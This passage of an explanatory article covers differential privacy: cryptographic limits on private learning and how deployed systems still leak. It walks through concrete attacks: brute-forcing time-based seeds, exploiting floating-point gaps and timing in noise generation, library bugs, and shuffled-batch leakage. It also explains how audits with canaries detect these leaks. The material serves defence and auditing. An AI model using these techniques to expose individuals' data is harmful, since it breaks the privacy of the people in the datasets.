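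- Suppose that a fast private learner receives n random encrypted numbers and publishes an accurate rule. The rule mostly says yes to small numbers and no to large ones.
- Its answers must therefore change somewhere along the sample. For at least one sample number, the rule treats new numbers just below it differently from new numbers just above it, by a margin of order 1/n.
- By differential privacy, the rule would still do this if that sample number had not been in the data.
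- But then nothing in the data lies between the two groups of new numbers, so telling them apart would break the encryption.

The private version of Occam's razor gives a slow private learner, so privacy here requires more computing time but not an impractical amount of data.

The argument requires an encryption scheme whose comparisons are consistent even for malformed messages, because a PAC learner must work for any distribution of examples. Bun and Zhandry built one by attaching to each message a proof that it is well formed. The schemes they started from use either multilinear maps or program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. Both were speculative at the time. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built obfuscation from better-studied assumptions, including a variant of learning parity with noise.

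### The link to online learning

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them. The learner predicts each label, then sees the correct one, and tries to make few mistakes. For threshold rules over the numbers 1 to 1,024, the learner can predict using the middle of the range of thresholds that are still possible. Each mistake halves that range, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

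The Littlestone dimension of a class, d, is the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee for that class. (Here d no longer means the number of attributes.) Noga Alon, Badih Ghazi and their co-authors proved, in two papers, that a class has an (ε, δ)-private learner that needs only finitely many examples exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The number of examples needed is at most of order d⁶, ignoring logarithms, and at least of order log* d, the number of times one must take the logarithm of d to reach 1 or below.

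These bounds are far apart. For thresholds over a million numbers, d is about 20, so log* d is 4 and d⁶ is 64 million. But the lower bound grows without limit, so a private learner needs more and more examples as the range grows, and no private learner exists for thresholds over all the real numbers. An ordinary learner needs 59 examples for any range. The private version of Occam's razor does not contradict this, because it covers only finite sets of rules.

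The conversion from an online learner to a private one is also slow because it has to compute the Littlestone dimension of many smaller classes, which researchers believe is hard. Without privacy, the conversion only has to feed random examples to the online learner and keep its final rule.

Bun and colleagues showed that there is probably no fast general way to convert an online learner into a private one. Encrypted thresholds could not prove this because they have no fast online learner either. A learner that sees only the order of the numbers cannot find the middle of a range. The researchers therefore designed an encryption scheme that also reveals, for any three numbers in order, whether the gap between the first two is smaller than the gap between the last two, after rounding both gaps on a logarithmic scale. This is enough for an online learner to rule out a constant fraction of the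 possible thresholds with each mistake, but not enough for a fast private learner.

Their result needs strong assumptions, roughly those that make program obfuscation possible. A 2020 paper by Bun had already given a class with a fast private learner but no fast online learner, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under these assumptions, a fast learner of one kind does not guarantee a fast learner of the other.

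### The assumptions in 2026

The hardness of noisy parity and the results about classes without fast private or online learners are conditional, so a better algorithm could overturn them. The other results in this section are unconditional.

Researchers still treat learning parity with noise as hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) reviews the sparse version, in which each example involves only a few attributes, and improves one of the known algorithms. With 10,000 attributes, four in each example, and one label in a thousand wrong, the improved algorithm needs on the order of a million examples to tell the labels from coin flips, compared with ten million for the earlier method. An error rate that low makes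 the problem much easier than the standard one, in which a fixed share of labels is wrong. For many combinations of noise and sample size, nobody knows whether a fast algorithm exists.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Noisy parity already had an algorithm slightly faster than exponential, and the refutation does not by itself give a polynomial-time one. The refutation also led to slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, a basis for several new encryption standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers.

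The statement is mainly about a much faster quantum attack that Anthropic found on some structured lattices. Anthropic reported no improvement against unstructured lattices. Neither attack overturns the results on encrypted thresholds, which concern learners that run on ordinary computers. Refuting those results would take an attack that breaks the encryption in polynomial time on such a computer.

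## How can a system that claims the guarantee still leak, and how is that found?

A differential privacy guarantee proved for a mechanism on paper protects real people only if the curator keeps the raw data secret, nobody can predict the random draws, the program does exactly what the proof describes, and the unit of privacy covers what people want to hide.

Even an honest curator can expose raw data by accident. If the clinic's server writes the exact count of 83 carriers to an error log before it adds noise, anyone who can read the log learns the true answer.

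A system can leak if an attacker can reproduce its noise. Software draws noise from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Suppose a programmer uses the time of day in seconds as the seed. An insurer can then try all 86,400 seeds, subtract the noise each one produces from the published count, and look for the seed that leaves a whole number. A cryptographic generator with a secret seed prevents this.

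### Gaps in the noise

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number, but computers store floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. To make Laplace noise, a program typically draws a random fraction U, takes its logarithm and scales the result. U comes from a finite list, so the noise can take only certain values.

Suppose a crude computer keeps two decimal places and draws U from 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. For a count at ε = 1, the size of the noise is −ln U, which must be 0.11, 0.22, 0.36, 0.51, 0.69, 0.92, 1.20, 1.61 or 2.30. An insurer knows that the true count is 83 if Novak is a carrier and 82 if not. The clinic publishes 83.69. A count of 83 needs noise of 0.69, which is on the list, but a count of 82 needs 1.69, which is not, so Novak must be a carrier. This output is possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, so no finite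 ε bounds the ratio of its probabilities.

Real computers use far more digits but have the same kind of gaps. Ilya Mironov used these gaps in a working attack in 2012. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded against all four general-purpose privacy libraries he evaluated. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise. Against DP-SGD, the extended attack had a success rate of up to 92.56% in detecting whether a batch contained a particular record.

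Mironov's remedy, the snapping mechanism, rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid, which removes the revealing digits. Susag and Hsu wrote a program that computes the exact probability of every output, and used it to prove that an implementation of the snapping mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy. Their proof covers 16-bit numbers, whereas most statistical software uses 64-bit ones.

Google's libraries draw the noise from a discrete set of values and round to a fixed precision. According to *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), this method does not extend easily to the exponential mechanism, requires the curator to choose the precision in advance, and adds a small δ to the guarantee.

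### Running time

Discrete noise can also leak information through the time it takes to generate. Programs usually draw it by simulating coin tosses until the first head, so larger noise takes longer. Suppose the clinic publishes 86 and the delay suggests noise of size 3. An insurer deciding whether the true count is 82 or 83 concludes that it is 83. Jin and colleagues tested this attack on differentially private sums and succeeded up to 99.65% of the time. The attacker has to time the program accurately, for example by sharing a cloud server with it.

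The data can also affect the running time directly. If the clinic lets analysts submit their own counting functions, one of them can write a function that pauses for a second whenever it reaches Novak's record. The noise hides whether the record is there, but the delay reveals it. To prevent this, the curator must make every query take the same time whatever the data contain.

### Programs that do not match the proof

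Many leaks are ordinary programming mistakes. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, although they stopped checking each implementation at the first bug. Among them were:

- **SmartNoise SDK** caps extreme values before computing a covariance matrix, but then computes the matrix from the uncapped data. One outlier can move the result by any amount, while the noise is only large enough for capped values.
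- **Synthcity** uses a formula for the noise that gives zero at some settings, so the program publishes exact values.
- **MOSTLY AI's** data engine can run two mechanisms on the same column, each at the full ε, but records the cost of only one.
- **Diffprivlib** reads the list of possible labels for logistic regression from the data. If a single patient has a rare diagnosis, the model gains a category for it, which reveals that such a patient exists.

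One method needs only two runs of the program. The first uses one dataset and records the result of every noisy step. The second uses a neighbouring dataset and replays the recorded results instead of drawing new noise. Outside the noisy steps, the program should behave identically both times, and any difference is a leak. The method also measures how much the input to each noisy step changes between the runs. In one example, a program doubles a count but declares a sensitivity of 1. Adding one record changes the input by 2, which exposes the mistake. The method can miss a bug that neither dataset triggers.

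### Tuning outside the budget

Private training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the batch size, as Bao and Bindschaedler note, so developers try many of them. If they compare the results on private data and report only the winning run's ε, that figure is too low.

Suppose a training run produces a good model with probability 2/3 if Novak's record is in the data and 1/3 if it is not, so one run has ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. A developer trains ten models and publishes the best. The published model is bad only if all ten are bad, which has a probability of 1 in 59,049 with Novak's record and 1,024 in 59,049 without it. The true ε is therefore ln 1,024, or about 6.9, ten times the figure for one run.

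In 2019, Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar found a way to tune with less privacy loss. After each run, the tuner flips a biased coin to determine whether to stop, then publishes only the best result. The total privacy loss is at most 3ε, provided that the ε for each run also covers the score used to compare the runs. Tuning on public data adds no privacy loss.

### One secret in many records

A program can match its proof and still leak a secret that appears in many records. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) considers a trading company that trains a code-completion model on its own files. If a secret algorithm appears in 30 files, a guarantee of ε = 1 per file barely protects it, and an employee from another team might get the model to reproduce it.

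One alternative makes the secret the unit of privacy. The company lists its secrets, marks the files that contain each one, and limits how much training can raise an attacker's chance of reconstructing it. Secrets that appear in many files would need more noise, so the algorithm uses those files less often. In experiments, this cut the noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with DP-SGD on the whole dataset.

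The promise is weaker than differential privacy because it treats each secret's existence, and the list of files containing it, as public. It also holds only if the company finds every copy of each secret. Ganesh and colleagues call defining and locating the secrets perhaps the most challenging part.

### Shuffled batches

The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD assumes that batches are drawn independently, a scheme called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of equal size, because this is faster and suits the hardware. Developers have often trained with shuffled batches but reported the ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

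Equal batch sizes can reveal which batch contains a record. Suppose every batch holds 100 examples and an attacker knows which batch each example other than Novak's is in. The batch with only 99 known examples must contain Novak's record. Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, so the positions of the other examples reveal nothing about Novak's. The attacker sees only noisy sums, but if the other examples all push the model in the same direction, each sum gives some indication of how many of them it contains.

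*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares ε under Poisson sampling and shuffling for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁶. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. Without shuffling it is 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. Shuffling never gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed order, so a developer who shuffles can safely report the ε for unshuffled data.

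The better remedy is to sample as the proof assumes. This produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the hardware, so Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set a maximum size, discarded any excess examples at random and filled smaller batches with dummy examples that have no effect. They adjusted the privacy calculation to allow for the discarded examples. At the same noise level, their models were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling.

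Poisson sampling may not be the best scheme either. In 1,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1%, an example takes part ten times on average, but about three in a thousand take part 20 times or more and are harder to hide. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) instead uses every example in exactly k randomly chosen steps. Across more than 60 realistic settings, this needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling. The advantage disappears when the noise is very large.

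Practice has been slow to change. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still favour shuffling.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

An audit tests a claimed ε by attacking the system. The auditor plants a record, called a canary, and runs the mechanism many times with it and many times without it. After each run, an attack guesses whether the canary was there. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on membership tests gives a lower bound on ε:

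ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

The same formula with the two kinds of answer swapped gives a second bound, and the auditor uses the larger.

Suppose a developer claims ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The attack answers "in" for 500 of the first group and 5 of the second, so the measured rates are 50% and 0.5%, and the formula gives 4.6. But the five false alarms may have been lucky. A standard confidence calculation shows, with 95% confidence, that the true-positive rate is at least 46.8% and the false-positive rate at most 1.16%. The formula then gives

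ln(0.468/0.0116) ≈ 3.7.

The claim of 3 is therefore false, unless the audit's result falls within its 5% chance of error. The calculation is valid only if the auditor fixes the attack's threshold before seeing these results. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which uses whole users as canaries, therefore sets the threshold on separate data.

Testing a large ε requires training many models. Even an attack that classifies all 2,000 models correctly proves only that ε is at least 5.6, because 1,000 runs without a false positive cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 0.37%. Disproving a claim of ε = 8 takes at least about 11,000 models of each kind.

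### What audits of shuffling found

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited 101 combinations of settings from two published papers on private training. To make 10 million runs of each practical, they used a simplified mechanism that produces the noisy sums without training a network. In about two thirds of the combinations, they measured substantially more leakage under shuffling than the Poisson calculation allows. The table shows the largest gap for some of the datasets.

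| Dataset | ε for Poisson sampling | Audited lower bound under shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These audits assume an attacker who chooses the gradients of all the other examples. In audits of real networks at a batch size of 100, a less powerful attacker, who could alter only the target and the last example in each batch, did almost as well. When the attacker controlled only the target, the audits always measured less than the claimed ε. The claims are still false, since differential privacy must hold against the strongest attackers, but an ordinary attacker would learn much less.

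The audited ε also depends on batch size. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, it was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

Some programs mistakenly cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, instead of shuffling the examples first. In public code for ordinary, non-private training, Annamalai and colleagues found about 290 files that did this and about 10,800 that used the correct order. With the wrong order, the audit measured an ε of 1.00, while the claimed value was 0.1.

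### Audits from a single training run

Training a large model thousands of times to audit it is impractical, but in 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many test examples, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor uses an attack to guess which canaries were included, and may skip the doubtful cases. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes how to derive a lower bound on ε from the number of correct guesses.

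Under pure differential privacy, the accuracy of each guess in a membership test is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If 95 guesses out of 100 are right, the true accuracy is at least 89.8% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.898/0.102), or about 2.2. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5.

Counting right and wrong guesses discards information about how clearly each canary showed up. The auditor in *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information. It sees every noisy update, measures how strongly each one aligns with a canary's gradient, and adds up these measurements over the whole run. The totals closely follow one bell curve for canaries in the data and another for those left out, and the distance between the curves gives ε. With a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, the centres of the curves are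 a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, this method gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 from two earlier single-run methods. The improvement depends on the totals following bell curves and on the other examples not leaning towards the canaries. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the curves fit closely at their settings and check the second condition by experiment. A bound based only on counting guesses needs neither condition, so it is safer evidence against a developer who disputes the result.

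A very strange canary is easy to detect but may be hard for a model to learn during light fine-tuning. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use a language model to write canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words. The texts are unusual but still resemble real data. Because they contain nothing private, the auditor can insert them several times to test how well the training protects a secret shared by a small group.

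Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic data, which is model-generated text released in place of the private originals. They fine-tune a second model on the synthetic text and test whether it assigns the canaries higher probability than similar unused texts. This detects influence spread thinly across the dataset, which a search for copied phrases would miss. Their main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so they measure memorisation and do not test a claimed ε.

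### What an audit cannot show

If an audit's lower bound on ε is above the claimed value, it disproves the claim at the stated level of confidence. A lower bound below the claimed value proves very little, because the attack may be weak, the canaries may not be the worst case, or the leak may be rare. For example, suppose a developer claims δ = 10⁻⁹, but a bug publishes the entire database once in 100,000 runs. An auditor who runs the program 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the leak.

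Audits can still support a proof by showing that its bound is not far above what attackers can achieve. Gomez and colleagues report that the ε calculated by numerical accountants nearly matches the ε measured in audits of DP-SGD where the attacker chooses the whole training set, so the calculated ε is close to the real one against such attackers. For weaker attackers, the gap between the calculated and measured values could come from real protection or from a poor attack, and the audit does not show which.

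A failed audit also doesn't show where the mistake is. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend testing the parts of a program separately, which takes much less computation than attacking the whole program.

### Reducing trust in the curator

In federated learning, people's devices compute updates to a shared model and send them to a server, so the raw data stay on the devices. The updates can still reveal the data. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. Each pair of devices shares a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every message looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the total.

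The devices can also add the privacy noise. If 3,000 phones each add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.077, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 4.22, as much as a trusted curator would add to a count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. This gives the accuracy of the central model without letting anyone see an individual's data. In practice, the devices use a discrete version of the noise, because secure aggregation works with whole numbers. If a third of the phones drop out, the standard deviation falls to 3.4 and the guarantee weakens, so designers have to add extra noise to allow for dropouts.

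Another approach keeps a central server but uses a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and devices encrypt their data so that only that program can read them. If the source code is public, outsiders can check that it adds the noise. People then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the curator, and researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. The owner can still time the program, so the timing attack on discrete noise remains a threat.

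A curator can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a computation followed a stated procedure without revealing its inputs. Cebere and colleagues point out that such a proof shows only that the program that ran matches its description, not that the description satisfies differential privacy. If the stated procedure computes a covariance matrix from uncapped data, as the SmartNoise code did, the proof will still be valid.
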